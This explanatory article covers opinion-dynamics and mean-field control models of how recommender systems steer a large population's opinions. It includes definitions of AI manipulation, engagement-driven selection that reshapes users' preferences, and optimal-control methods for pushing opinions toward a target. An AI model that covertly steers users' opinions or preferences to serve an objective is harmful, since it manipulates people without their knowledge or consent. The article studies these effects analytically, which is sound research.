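# How a single recommender-like AI system can steer the opinions and preferences of a large population

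## What does it mean for one system to steer a population's opinions?

A recommender is a system that chooses what each user sees and learns from the user's reactions. Recommenders order the posts in social network feeds, pick the next video on a video site and select the products an online shop displays. The largest serve hundreds of millions of people. Those people also read and answer one another, so a change in what a recommender shows can shift the opinions of a population as well as those of individual users. The mathematical study of that possibility combines two older fields, opinion dynamics, which models how people change their views after hearing others, and control theory, a branch of engineering that studies which inputs bring a changing system to a desired state.

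A small ranking change at the social network X, formerly Twitter, gives an idea of the scale. On July 13, 2026, X announced that it would make posts more visible to the author's "mutuals", people who follow the author and whom the author follows back. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, who explained that the ranking had lacked information about mutuals and that replies had come to feel like a "battleground with people you don't recognize" as a result. X had about 550 million users in March 2026, according to a SpaceX filing that Social Media Today summarized.

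The announced change came from editing a single weight. X publishes code for its feed and describes each post's score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement, which means clicks, replies, viewing time and similar reactions that a platform measures and rewards. The numbers here come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code. For every user and post, a model estimates about sixty quantities, mostly probabilities, such as how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it or block its author. The system multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply usually has a weight of 5, but the reply weight is now 20 for an original post by someone the user follows who also follows them. If the model gives such a post a 10% chance of a reply, the reply term adds 2.0 to its score, up from 0.5. At a 1%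 chance, the gain is only 0.15. The change therefore mainly favors posts from mutual follows that the model predicts the user is likely to reply to. A single edit like this can reorder the feeds of millions of people without their knowledge.

Models of how such an edit affects opinions represent opinions as numbers. An opinion is a person's position on a question, written as a number (say, from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support) or as a vector when there are several questions. A preference is how much a person values each kind of item. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual way to represent preferences: the user and the item each get a vector, and the predicted score is the inner product of the two. Suppose the first coordinate stands for drama over comedy and the second for romance over horror. For a user at (0.8,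 −0.5), the predicted score is 0.78 for a film at (0.6, −0.6) and 0.20 for a film at (0.5, 0.4), so the recommender shows the first film. A person's preferences don't always match their opinions, since plenty of people enjoy watching politicians they disagree with.

De Pasquale and her co-authors treat users and the recommender as one coupled system that forms a closed loop. Recommendations change users, the recommender learns from their reactions, and its next recommendations reflect those reactions.

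### Three rules for how opinions change

A model also needs a rule for how people respond to others' opinions. Three rules recur in the literature, and the same three people can illustrate each one. Ana's opinion starts at −0.6, Ben's at 0 and Chloe's at 0.9.

The oldest of the three is DeGroot averaging, after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

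$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at time $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$'s opinion. Each person's weights add up to one. Let everyone give weight one half to their own opinion and one quarter to each of the other two. After one step, Ana is at −0.075, Ben at 0.075 and Chloe at 0.30. Every step shrinks the gaps between them to a quarter of their previous size, so all three opinions approach 0.10.

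A recommender changes the weights in this rule by affecting who hears whom. Suppose a new ranking fills Ana's and Ben's feeds with Chloe's posts, so that they each give Chloe weight one half and give each other none, while Chloe's own weights stay the same. The three still reach agreement, but at 0.30 instead of 0.10, even though nobody has made a new argument.

DeGroot averaging leads to complete agreement in any reasonably well-connected group, which real societies rarely show. Friedkin–Johnsen averaging, from the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, keeps people partly anchored to a fixed innate opinion $u_i$:

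$$x_i(t+1) = (1-s_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + s_i\, u_i$$

The person's stubbornness $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on their innate opinion. At $s_i = 0$ the rule reduces to DeGroot's. Suppose the starting opinions are innate, the weights are the same as before and everyone's stubbornness is one half. Ana's first step averages the DeGroot result (−0.075) with her innate opinion (−0.6), which puts her at about −0.34. Ben moves to 0.04 and Chloe to 0.60. In the long run they settle near −0.30, 0.04 and 0.56, so a little over half of the original distance between them remains.

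Bounded confidence, in the version of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, makes people ignore views too far from their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{\sum_j c_{ij}(t)\, x_j(t)}{\sum_j c_{ij}(t)}$$

Here $c_{ij}(t)$ is 1 if the opinions of $i$ and $j$ are at most a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ apart, and 0 otherwise. Each person therefore takes the plain average of all opinions within that distance, including their own. With $\varepsilon = 0.7$, Ana and Ben listen to each other and meet at −0.3, while Chloe, who is 0.9 away from Ben, listens to nobody else and stays at 0.9. The process then stops. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) restates the known result that it always stops after finitely many steps, with any remaining camps further apart than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 instead, Ben and Chloe also listen to each other. Averaging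 with Ben brings Ana and Chloe within range of each other, and after two steps all three agree at about 0.083. This modest change in tolerance turns a lasting split into consensus, and it also moves the average, which began at 0.10. As *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) points out, this rule preserves the mean opinion only when the starting opinions lie symmetrically around it.

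All three rules make the substantial assumption that people move only toward what they hear. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also describe distancing, in which a message pushes the listener away, and directional updating, in which any message on one side of neutral moves the listener further toward that side. They warn that different mechanisms can produce the same observed change, which matters for experiments. If a mild opponent of a policy hears a strong opponent and becomes more opposed, averaging and directional updating explain the shift equally well. But averaging never moves the listener past the speaker, while under directional updating two people who already agree can drive each other to the extreme.

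### From many people to one distribution

Following 550 million separate opinions is impractical, but for many purposes we need only the opinion distribution, which is the share of the population holding each opinion, regardless of who holds it. For example, under bounded confidence in a fully mixed population, the average that influences a person at 0.2 depends only on how many people hold each opinion within reach.

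Larger populations are also easier to predict, because chance averages out. Suppose each person meets one other at random, who is equally likely to be a supporter or an opponent. Among 1,000 people, the share who meet a supporter typically differs from one half by about 1.6 percentage points. Among 550 million, it differs by about 0.002 points. Each person's effect on the average is also inversely proportional to the size of the population. In a very large population, changes in the overall distribution of opinions are therefore nearly predictable, even though changes in any one person's opinion are not. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) recommends this population-level description for very large groups. Its exact form is called the mean-field limit.

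A distribution of opinions alone omits who follows whom. X's new rule acts on those connections, so a model of the rule would need separate distributions for different groups or a description of the network. The distribution also omits which people have changed their opinions, so it would stay the same if Ana and Chloe traded opinions.

### What polarization means

Much of the disagreement among models over whether recommenders polarize people comes from the word itself. Four meanings are in common use.

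In work built on averaging rules, polarization usually means the spread of opinions. *Towards Consensus* (2022) defines it as the sum of squared distances from the mean opinion, $\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$, which is the variance multiplied by the number of people. Psychologists often mean distance from neutral, which grows when a discussion group that leans one way becomes more extreme together. A third meaning is a split into two camps of about equal size. Political scientists also study affective polarization, the dislike of opponents. They measure it with survey questions about feelings toward groups, and it can't be determined from a list of people's opinions.

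The first three can give opposite verdicts on the same population:

| Opinions in the population | Variance | Average distance from neutral | Two equal camps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | No |
| Half at −0.9, half at 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Half at −0.1, half at 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | No |

According to a review by Starnini's group, most researchers agree that polarization is minimal at complete consensus and maximal when two equal camps hold opposite extremes. There is no standard ranking for cases in between. The review treats extremeness as a separate phenomenon, which seems sensible, since a population that unanimously holds an extreme view is not divided.

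Depending on the measure, a reader could take the same model as evidence for harmony or for permanent division. In the DeGroot example, every gap between opinions shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, so the variance falls by a factor of sixteen each time and approaches zero. The relative spacing of the opinions stays the same. Sarle's bimodality coefficient, a statistic used to detect two humps in a distribution, depends only on that spacing and so does not change. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, variance in DeGroot's model goes to zero while measures of this kind settle at a value that depends on the social network. Harmony seems the better reading when the remaining gaps are too small for anyone to notice.

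Dispersion is how widely opinions vary across a population, while segregation is how much people mix only with those who share their views. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), a study that simulates users with language models, measures the two separately. One can rise while the other falls.

### Influence, steering and manipulation

Influence is any effect of a system on what people think or want. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly 5,000 users in which switching on X's algorithmic feed appeared to make political opinions more conservative. By itself, a result like this shows only influence, because the shift may have served no purpose.

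A system steers a population's opinions when its effect on them serves an objective. Estrada and her co-authors describe the clearest case: a controller picks a target opinion and chooses how hard to push each person, balancing the remaining distance from the target against the effort of pushing. They call any control of this kind manipulation, which is convenient in mathematics but puts a vaccination campaign in the same class as a fraud.

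*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers four narrower criteria. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Its behavior shows *intent* if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects an objective. This definition does not imply that the system is conscious, and it does not excuse the designers. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* means, roughly, that a person would have been better off without the system's action.

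None of the four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) is enough alone. A system may have an incentive but lack the data or capacity to act on it. Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Much of the software people use every day is obscure to them, so a definition based on covertness alone would include far too much. Harm has to be measured against a baseline, an account of how people would have developed without the system. Choosing that baseline is a political decision as much as a technical one, because the alternative to a ranked feed could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. But a definition that leaves out harm would include software that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more, an example from Carroll's group. That software is designed to change what its users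 believe, and the students may well have asked for it.

Covertness is the most disputed of the four. Carroll and colleagues lean toward requiring it, because they regard an influence attempt that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy but cautions against tying the definition to it too closely, since it sometimes fails. This caution is relevant to recommenders because most users know that a ranking exists, but very few know how it affects them.

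A system can steer opinions without anyone intending it to. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a ranking model gives a calm post a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and an angry post a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a reply. With X's ordinary weights for those two reactions, the calm post scores 0.20 and the angry one 0.525, so the angry post ranks higher even though no engineer wrote a rule about anger. Suppose the company also tests two versions of its ranking each month and keeps whichever produces more engagement. If one version wins because a month of quarrels has made its users quicker to quarrel, the company keeps it without learning why, and repeated tests select for rankings that change people in this way.

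Carroll and colleagues think such selection pressure is possible even in systems that optimize only for short-term reactions. They note that platforms have needed explicit rules to demote angry posts and clickbait, though they grant that supply and demand may explain part of the problem. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) described a study in which X's ranking treated outrage as a sign of interest.

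Whether the monthly tests amount to manipulation depends partly on which standard of intent applies. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several, including the designers' intent, the user's intent and the foreseeable effect of the system. The company in the example is innocent if the designers' intent is the standard, but if foreseeable effect is the standard, it stops being innocent once someone shows it what its tests have been selecting for.

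## How can the opinions of a very large population be controlled mathematically?

Mean-field control steers the distribution of opinions across a population rather than each person's opinion individually. In principle, a controller could calculate the least intervention needed to bring every person's opinion to a target, but this is infeasible for hundreds of millions of people who all affect one another. *Mean field control hierarchy* (Albi, Choi and colleagues, 2016) applies mean-field control to opinions. It describes the controller as a government, but the mathematics would be the same for a recommender.

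### From N people to one equation

Start with $N$ people. Over a short time $dt$, person $i$'s opinion changes by

$$dx_i = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} P(x_i,x_j)\,(x_j-x_i) + f_i\Big)\,dt + \sigma\, dB_i$$

The sum is the pull of other people on person $i$, and $P(x_i,x_j)$ sets how strongly $i$ responds to $j$. If $P$ is always 1, this is DeGroot averaging in continuous time, where everyone hears everyone. If $P$ is 1 for nearby opinions and 0 for distant ones, it is a version of bounded confidence. The controller's push on person $i$ is $f_i$. The last term represents everything else that happens to a person. In it, $B_i$ is Brownian motion, the usual model of many small random shocks, and is independent across people. On their own, the shocks would add $\sigma^2$ to the variance of opinions per unit of time.

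To get an equation for the distribution, let the push depend on a person's opinion and the time but not on their identity, so that $f_i = f(x_i,t)$. The pull of other people is already an average over the population. In a large population it depends only on the opinion distribution $\mu$:

$$\mathcal{P}[\mu](x) = \int P(x,y)\,(y-x)\,\mu(y,t)\,dy$$

Everyone at opinion $x$ therefore drifts at the same velocity, $v = \mathcal{P}[\mu] + f$.

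Now take any smooth function $\varphi$ and follow its average over the population. Choosing $\varphi(x)=x$ tracks the mean opinion, for example, and $\varphi(x)=x^2$ helps track the spread. In time $dt$ the average changes by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\Big(\varphi'(x_i)\,v(x_i,t)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\varphi''(x_i)\Big)dt+\frac{\sigma}{N}\sum_i \varphi'(x_i)\,dB_i$$

The term with $\varphi''$ is there because random steps in opposite directions don't cancel for a curved function. Someone at 0 who steps 0.1 either way ends up with $x^2 = 0.01$ in both cases. The final sum is the only part that is still random. It adds up $N$ independent shocks and divides by $N$, so its typical size shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ and it disappears in the limit. What remains must hold for every choice of $\varphi$. Integrating by parts moves the derivatives from $\varphi$ to $\mu$ and gives the Fokker–Planck equation:

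$$\partial_t \mu = -\,\partial_x\big(v\,\mu\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\partial_{xx}\mu$$

The first term on the right moves people's opinions at velocity $v$, and the second spreads them out. $N$ no longer appears in this mean-field limit, so the problem is no harder for 550 million people than for 550,000.

For the case without noise, Albi and colleagues prove that the optimal controls converge too, which does not follow from the convergence of the distribution alone. From the optimal controls for larger and larger $N$, one can always pick out a sequence that approaches an optimal control of the limiting equation. The proof requires $P$ to vary gradually with the two opinions, and it limits both the strength of the push and how sharply the push differs between neighboring opinions. Bounded confidence with a hard cutoff fails the condition on $P$. With noise, and opinions confined to a bounded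 range, they show the weaker result that an optimal control of the limiting equation exists, even for such a $P$.

### The controller's cost and the value of moving people

The controller wants opinions near a target $x_d$ over a campaign of length $T$, and pushing is costly:

$$J = \int_0^T\!\!\int \Big(\tfrac12 (x-x_d)^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2} f(x,t)^2\Big)\,\mu(x,t)\,dx\,dt$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes effort. The average squared distance from the target equals the squared distance of the mean from the target plus the variance, so the objective penalizes disagreement even when the mean is exactly at the target. A manipulator who prefers a divided population needs a different first term but can use the same method.

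To find the best push, define $\psi(x,t)$ as the future cost that an additional person at opinion $x$ would bring, per unit of population. The optimal push is then

$$f = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\partial_x\psi$$

In words, push people in the direction in which the future cost falls, and push half as hard if effort is twice as expensive. The value function $\psi$ obeys an equation of its own, which runs backward from $\psi(x,T)=0$, since no cost is left once the campaign is over:

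$$-\partial_t\psi = \tfrac12 (x-x_d)^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}f^2 + v\,\partial_x\psi+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\partial_{xx}\psi+\int P(y,x)\,(x-y)\,\partial_y\psi(y,t)\,\mu(y,t)\,dy$$

The first two terms are the cost this person creates now. The next two account for where the person will drift and how chance will scatter them. The integral accounts for the person's influence on everybody else: someone at $y$ moves toward $x$ with strength $P(y,x)$, and $\partial_y\psi$ is the price of that movement. (The conditions printed in *Mean field control hierarchy* have different signs and a factor of one half in the interaction term. The versions here follow from differentiating that paper's own Lagrangian.)

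The forward equation for $\mu$ depends on the push, which comes from $\psi$, and the backward equation for $\psi$ depends on $\mu$, so the two must be solved together. Albi and colleagues guess a push, run the distribution forward, run the value backward, update the push, and repeat, usually only a few times. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of coordinates in an opinion, and they consider it feasible up to about three. That is enough to represent a position on one or two political questions, but far too few for a preference vector with dozens of coordinates.

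### Mean-field control and mean-field games

Mean-field control is easy to confuse with a mean-field game, which also has a forward and a backward equation. In a game, each of many small players chooses their own push to minimize their own cost function, and takes the distribution as given because one person among millions can't shift it. A solution is an equilibrium, in which the distribution that players expect is the one their choices produce. Users who adjust their clicks to train their own feeds are players in such a game. In mean-field control, a single controller chooses the push for everyone and accounts for how that choice changes the distribution.

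With the cost above, the whole difference lies in the integral at the end of the backward equation. A player has no reason to price their influence on others, so the player's equation lacks that term. (If the cost depended directly on the distribution, for instance by penalizing distance from the mean, the controller's equation would gain one more term that the player's lacks.)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Everyone starts at the same opinion, away from the target, and there is no noise. Each person is drawn toward the population mean at rate $a = 0.1$, the weight on effort is $\gamma = 100$, and the campaign has no end date. The controller closes the gap to the target at rate $1/\sqrt{\gamma} = 0.1$ per unit of time. Players with the same individual costs close it at rate $\tfrac12(\sqrt{a^2+4/\gamma}-a)$, which is about 0.062. They make less effort because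 each expects the population mean to pull them back, whereas the controller moves the mean too. Although each player makes the best available choice given the others, each has a total cost about 12% higher than under the controller. If people ignored each other ($a=0$), the two rates would be equal.

### Cheaper approximations

Solving the full problem requires planning over the entire campaign, with the whole distribution in view. Albi, Herty and Pareschi (2014), in *Kinetic description of optimal control problems and applications to opinion consensus*, use a much simpler controller that looks only one time step ahead. Engineers call this instantaneous control, the shortest version of model predictive control. The controller sends everyone the same push $u$. When people influence each other symmetrically, minimizing the cost over a step of length $\Delta t$ gives

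$$u = -\frac{\Delta t}{\gamma+\Delta t^2}\,(m-x_d)$$

where $m$ is the mean opinion. The push is simply proportional to how far the mean is from the target, and nothing has to run backward.

They then apply the same rule to two people at a time. Whenever two people talk, each moves toward the other, and the control shifts both by the same amount. Suppose Ana is at −0.6, Chloe is at 0.9, and the target is 0.5. If each moves a tenth of the way toward the other, conversation alone would put them at −0.45 and 0.75. If the control also moves their average a tenth of the way to the target, it adds 0.035 to both, so they end at −0.415 and 0.785. Chloe was already past the target, so the control pushes her away from it. The gap between the two shrinks from 1.5 to 1.2, as it would have without the control.

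Splitting the population into pairs does, however, change the push each person receives. If Ana meets Ben, who is at 0, the push is 0.08 instead of 0.035. The average push on a person at $x$, taken over all possible partners, is proportional to $x_d - (x+m)/2$. Because this depends on the person's own opinion, the pairwise version is not quite a broadcast, and it can narrow the whole population's opinions even though it can't narrow the gap within any one conversation.

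Albi and colleagues also require the control to be weak compared with the receptiveness of the least receptive listener, so that it doesn't push opinions off the end of the scale. If people at the extremes don't listen to others at all, no control of this kind meets the requirement. Albi and colleagues think this reflects how hard extreme opinions are to change.

A controller may also work through other people. Albi, Pareschi and Zanella (2014), in *Boltzmann type control of opinion consensus through leaders*, divide the population into leaders and followers and control only the leaders. The leaders' cost has two parts, distance from the target, with weight $1-q$, and distance from the followers' mean opinion, with weight $q$. The paper describes the first motive as radical and the second as populist. When influence is symmetric within each group and followers listen equally to every leader,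 the two means obey

$$\dot m_L = A\big[(1-q)(x_d-m_L)+q\,(m_F-m_L)\big],\qquad \dot m_F = B\,(m_L-m_F)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the speeds at which leaders and followers adjust. Both means reach the target as long as $q$ is below 1. But pandering is slow. With $A=B=1$, the long-run rate of approach is $1-\sqrt q$, so it falls from 0.29 at $q=0.5$ to 0.05 at $q=0.9$.

The paper's motivation is that leaders must stay close to their followers to influence them, which gives leaders a reason to pander. These equations leave that reason out, because the simplified followers respond at the same rate however far away the leader is. Under bounded confidence, a leader who went straight to the target might lose the followers on the way.

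*Mean field control hierarchy* compares three controls to see how much quality such shortcuts give up. Instantaneous control takes the least computation. It is used here in a personalized form, which in the limit pulls each person toward the target with a strength proportional to their distance from it. Finite-horizon control takes more computation. It works out in advance the best plan over the whole campaign for two people who influence only each other, then applies that plan at every meeting. The full mean-field optimum takes the most. For the first two controls, the computer simulates random pairs from a sample of 500,000 people, so the work grows in proportion to the sample size. If everyone interacted with everyone, it would grow with the square of the sample size.

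One test used the Hegselmann–Krause model, with opinions initially spread almost evenly from −1 to 1, people influenced only by opinions within 0.15 of their own, and a target opinion of 0. Without control, the population split into several clusters. Instantaneous control, which looks one step ahead, brought it slowly to consensus with a cost-function value of 0.8807, 58% above the full optimum of 0.5570. Finite-horizon control, which uses a two-person plan, was faster and had a value of 0.6079, 9% above the optimum.

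In a second test, people repelled each other, so without control their opinions clustered at both ends of the scale. All three controls instead gathered opinions around a target of −0.5, and got them closer to it when control effort was penalized less. Finite-horizon control again nearly matched the optimum.

It is somewhat surprising that the two-person plan works so well, since it ignores everyone outside the conversation. Albi and colleagues do not prove a bound on the resulting loss and leave the question open. Because the printed optimality conditions contain errors, 0.5570 is best read as the lowest cost found, not a proven minimum. Still, the ranking suggests that a system with a fairly crude model of social influence could come close to the best achievable steering if it plans ahead.

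### One message for everyone, or one for each person

A television channel sends everyone the same input, whereas a recommender can fit the input to each user's state. The difference between broadcast and personalized control is easiest to see in a linear example, which is the author's illustration and comes from none of the papers. A person at $x$ moves according to

$$dx = \big[a\,(m-x)+b\,(u-x)\big]dt+\sigma\,dB$$

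The person drifts toward the population mean $m$ at rate $a$ and toward the displayed content $u$ at rate $b$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$.

Suppose first that $u$ is the same for everyone. Averaging over the population gives $\dot m = b\,(u-m)$, so the broadcast can take the mean anywhere. Subtracting this from the individual equation shows how a deviation from the mean, $z = x-m$, behaves:

$$dz = -(a+b)\,z\,dt+\sigma\,dB$$

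The variance settles at $\sigma^2/(2(a+b))$ whatever message $u$ the broadcaster sends, even if the message changes every day. Broadcasting still narrows the spread of opinions, because everyone hears the same message.

Now let the system show a person at $x$ the content

$$u = m^* + c\,(x-m)$$

Here $m^*$ is the mean that the controller wants and $c$ sets how far the content follows the user's own deviation. If the mean and its target are both 0, someone at 0.4 sees content at 0 when $c=0$, at 0.4 when $c=1$, and at 0.5 when $c=1.25$. The mean still obeys $\dot m = b\,(m^*-m)$, with no $c$ in it. Deviations now shrink at rate $a+b(1-c)$, so the steady variance is

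$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\,\big(a+b\,(1-c)\big)}$$

With $a=0.1$, $b=0.2$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, this gives:

| $c$ | What a user sees | Steady variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | The mirror image of their own deviation | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 0 | The same content as everyone else | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| 1 | Their own deviation, matched | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| 1.25 | Their own deviation, exaggerated by a quarter | 0.100 | 0.32 |
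| 1.5 | Their own deviation, exaggerated by half | No steady state | Keeps growing |

The variance at $c=1$ is the same as with no content ($b=0$), because matched content pushes everyone by the same amount. When $c$ is above 1, the system pushes people apart while they pull each other together, and the two forces balance at $c = 1+a/b = 1.5$. Noise then accumulates until opinions reach the ends of their scale, or without limit if the scale has no ends. A modest increase in personalization, from $c=1.25$ to $c=1.5$, therefore turns a stable spread of opinions into one that keeps growing. Monitoring only the average opinion would not reveal this, because $c$ does not affect the average.

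This separation depends on people responding linearly. If they ignore distant views, a broadcaster's message also affects the spread of opinions, because it influences only people whose views are close to it. The best way to move the mean changes too. In *Optimal control in opinion dynamics models*, Kozitsin (2022) studies a population with five possible opinions, from far left to far right, in which a controller runs 40% of the accounts and decides what they post. In one scenario, people respond less to distant opinions, and everyone starts at the far right. To move them left, the best plan Kozitsin's algorithm found was to post the middle opinion for about the first half of the campaign, then the moderate-left one, and the far-left one only at the very end.

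Another scenario used response rates estimated from about 1.6 million users of an online social network. Even a population already at the far left was easier to keep there with moderate-left posts than with far-left ones, because people at the far left stayed there with probability 0.954 after contact with a moderate-left opinion and 0.947 after contact with a far-left one. A strategy that depends on a difference of 0.7 percentage points is fragile, but the example shows that the best message to send need not be the opinion the controller wants people to hold.

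### When the limit can be trusted

Real populations are finite, so a plan computed for the limit is only approximately right. Motte and Pham (2022), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process*, bound the error for a planner who controls $N$ interacting individuals in discrete time and discounts future rewards. They allow the planner to treat every individual differently and allow for common noise, meaning random events that hit everyone at once. The best achievable value for $N$ people differs from the limiting value by at most

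$$C\,M_N^{\kappa}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. The quantity $M_N$ measures how well a random sample of $N$ people represents a distribution. It depends on $d$, the number of coordinates needed to describe a person's state and the action applied to them together. For $d=2$ it shrinks like $N^{-1/2}\log N$, and for $d\ge 3$ like $N^{-1/d}$. They also show how to turn a nearly optimal rule for the limit into a nearly optimal rule for $N$ people, which is what a practitioner would want.

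For a population of 550 million, the size of X's, the rate depends strongly on $d$. Ignoring constants, it is about 0.0009 when the opinion and the recommendation are one number each ($d=2$), and about 0.13 when they are five numbers each ($d=10$). Halving the rate at $d=10$ would require 1,024 times as many people, which exceeds the world's population.

The exponent $\kappa$ can weaken the guarantee further. It is 1 if the planner is impatient or the system forgives small errors, and otherwise

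$$\kappa=\frac{|\ln\beta|}{\ln(2K)}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the next period's reward relative to this one's and $K$ measures how strongly today's differences carry over into tomorrow. For $\beta=0.95$ and $K=1$, $\kappa$ is only 0.074, and the comfortable 0.0009 becomes about 0.6. That guarantees almost nothing. These are worst-case bounds, and many models do far better. In the linear example above, people respond only to the mean, which a large population pins down very precisely. But for a patient system that acts on long preference vectors, a large user base alone doesn't justify the approximation.

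The derivation of the Fokker–Planck equation relied on shocks being independent across people. Common noise violates this assumption because everybody receives the same shock, so its effect doesn't average out as the population grows.

*Opinion dynamics in communities with major influencers and implicit social influence* (Coculescu, Motte and Pham, 2023) models people who each choose between two opinions by weighing what the public thinks against what a few major influencers say. People can't observe the whole public, so they rely on a survey of $M$ people. Either everyone reads the same survey or each person conducts their own. The paper proves the same error bounds for both cases, of order $1/\sqrt M$, even though the error in a shared survey pushes everyone in the same direction. With a single community and $M=1{,}000$, a person's estimate of public opinion is off by at most about 1.6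 percentage points on average in either case.

The bounds are equal partly because of what the paper measures. It measures the error in a single person's estimate, which doesn't depend on who else reads the survey. It also measures the share of people whose opinions differ from those they would have held with full information, and in that measure mistakes in opposite directions don't cancel. In the population's average opinion, mistakes from independent surveys would largely cancel, but those from a shared survey would not. The shared error shrinks only as the survey gets larger, regardless of how many people read it.

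The influencers are a stronger case because nothing shrinks their effect. In the simplest version, one influencer flips a fair coin at every step to choose position 0 or 1. The share of the public holding an opinion then becomes a weighted average of its previous value and the influencer's position. If the two weights are equal, the long-run share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so public opinion is as unpredictable as possible even with infinitely many people. If the influencer's weight is two thirds, the share never falls between one third and two thirds, because each choice of position puts it on one side of that range or the other.

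The mean-field limit still exists under common noise, but it is a random distribution that depends on the shared events. A controller therefore can't fix a schedule at the start and must adjust its influence as the distribution develops. A recommender is well placed to do this because it constantly collects reactions.

The last assumption is that anyone may meet anyone, which no social network satisfies. Kozitsin tested it by simulating 2,000 people on a random geometric network, in which only people who are close together in space have ties. He then compared the outcome with the mean-field prediction. With the response rates estimated from real users, the prediction was almost perfect, even when the controller switched messages halfway through, so network structure alone doesn't make the approximation inaccurate. The simulated population diverged from the prediction under the artificial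 rule in which people respond less to opinions far from their own.

Kozitsin attributes the failure to rules that contain deterministic outcomes, where certain pairs of opinions always produce the same result. A simpler explanation may be that the network matters less under the estimated rates than under the artificial rule. In the estimated rates, what a person does next depends very little on whom they hear. Someone at the far left, for example, stays there with a probability between 0.91 and 0.95 regardless of the other person's opinion. Under the artificial rule, a person who hears only people with the same opinion never changes, so a like-minded neighborhood can keep its opinion for a long time. Each comparison shows a single simulation run, which is too little to establish which explanation is right.

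If ties matter, a modeler can keep a separate distribution for each community, as Coculescu and colleagues do, and let influence between two people depend on their communities. This works when a few groups capture most of the structure, but it would miss much of the effect of a change like X's boost for mutual followers, which acts on ties within groups.

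## What does a recommender that maximizes engagement do to opinions?

The controllers in the mean-field models push people toward a target opinion. A commercial recommender usually has no such target. It maximizes engagement, and any change in opinions is a side effect. Some models predict that this side effect is polarization, as many people expect, while others predict agreement. Which one a model predicts depends on a few assumptions about users.

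### One user and a news feed

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, study the smallest possible closed loop, with one user and one news site. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) counts their model among the first of its kind. The user has an opinion $x$ between −1 and 1, and every article takes one of two positions, $p=-1$ or $p=1$. After each article, the opinion becomes

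$$x(t+1)=\alpha\,x_0+\beta\,x(t)+\gamma\,p(t),\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

The model is Friedkin–Johnsen averaging with a news feed in place of other people. Here $x_0$ is the user's innate opinion, $\alpha$ is the user's stubbornness, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the latest article.

The user clicks on an article with probability $(1+xp)/2$, so a user with opinion 0.6 clicks on 80% of the articles that support their side and 20% of those that oppose it. This confirmation bias affects only the clicks, because the headline moves the user's opinion by the same amount whether or not they click. Rossi and his co-authors chose this rule so that any bias in the opinion would have to come from the feed.

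The recommender compares how often the user has clicked on each position so far, then shows the more successful one with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other with probability $\varepsilon$. It doesn't estimate the user's opinion or plan ahead, so it has no learned incentive to change that opinion.

In a typical run, the feed settles on one position and shows it most of the time. The expected opinion then approaches

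$$\frac{\alpha x_0\pm\gamma(1-2\varepsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

with a plus sign if the feed settles on $p=1$ and a minus sign if it settles on $p=-1$. Take a mild supporter with $x_0=0.30$, and let $\alpha=\gamma=0.15$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. A supportive feed brings this person to 0.60 and an opposing feed to −0.30. If the site picked articles at random, the average would be 0.15. The recommender therefore shifts the long-run opinion by 0.45 in one direction or the other.

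Chance in the early clicks can decide which way a person's opinion moves. With these weights, both outcomes are possible for anyone whose innate opinion lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so two people with the same innate opinion can end up on opposite sides.

The click rate is 50% with random articles, 77% for the user at 0.60 and 63.5% for the user at −0.30. The site would earn more by shifting the second user's opinion to the supportive side, but nothing in its data shows this. At −0.30, the user clicks on 65% of opposing articles and 35% of supportive ones, so the feed seems to have chosen correctly, even though the feed itself created this preference.

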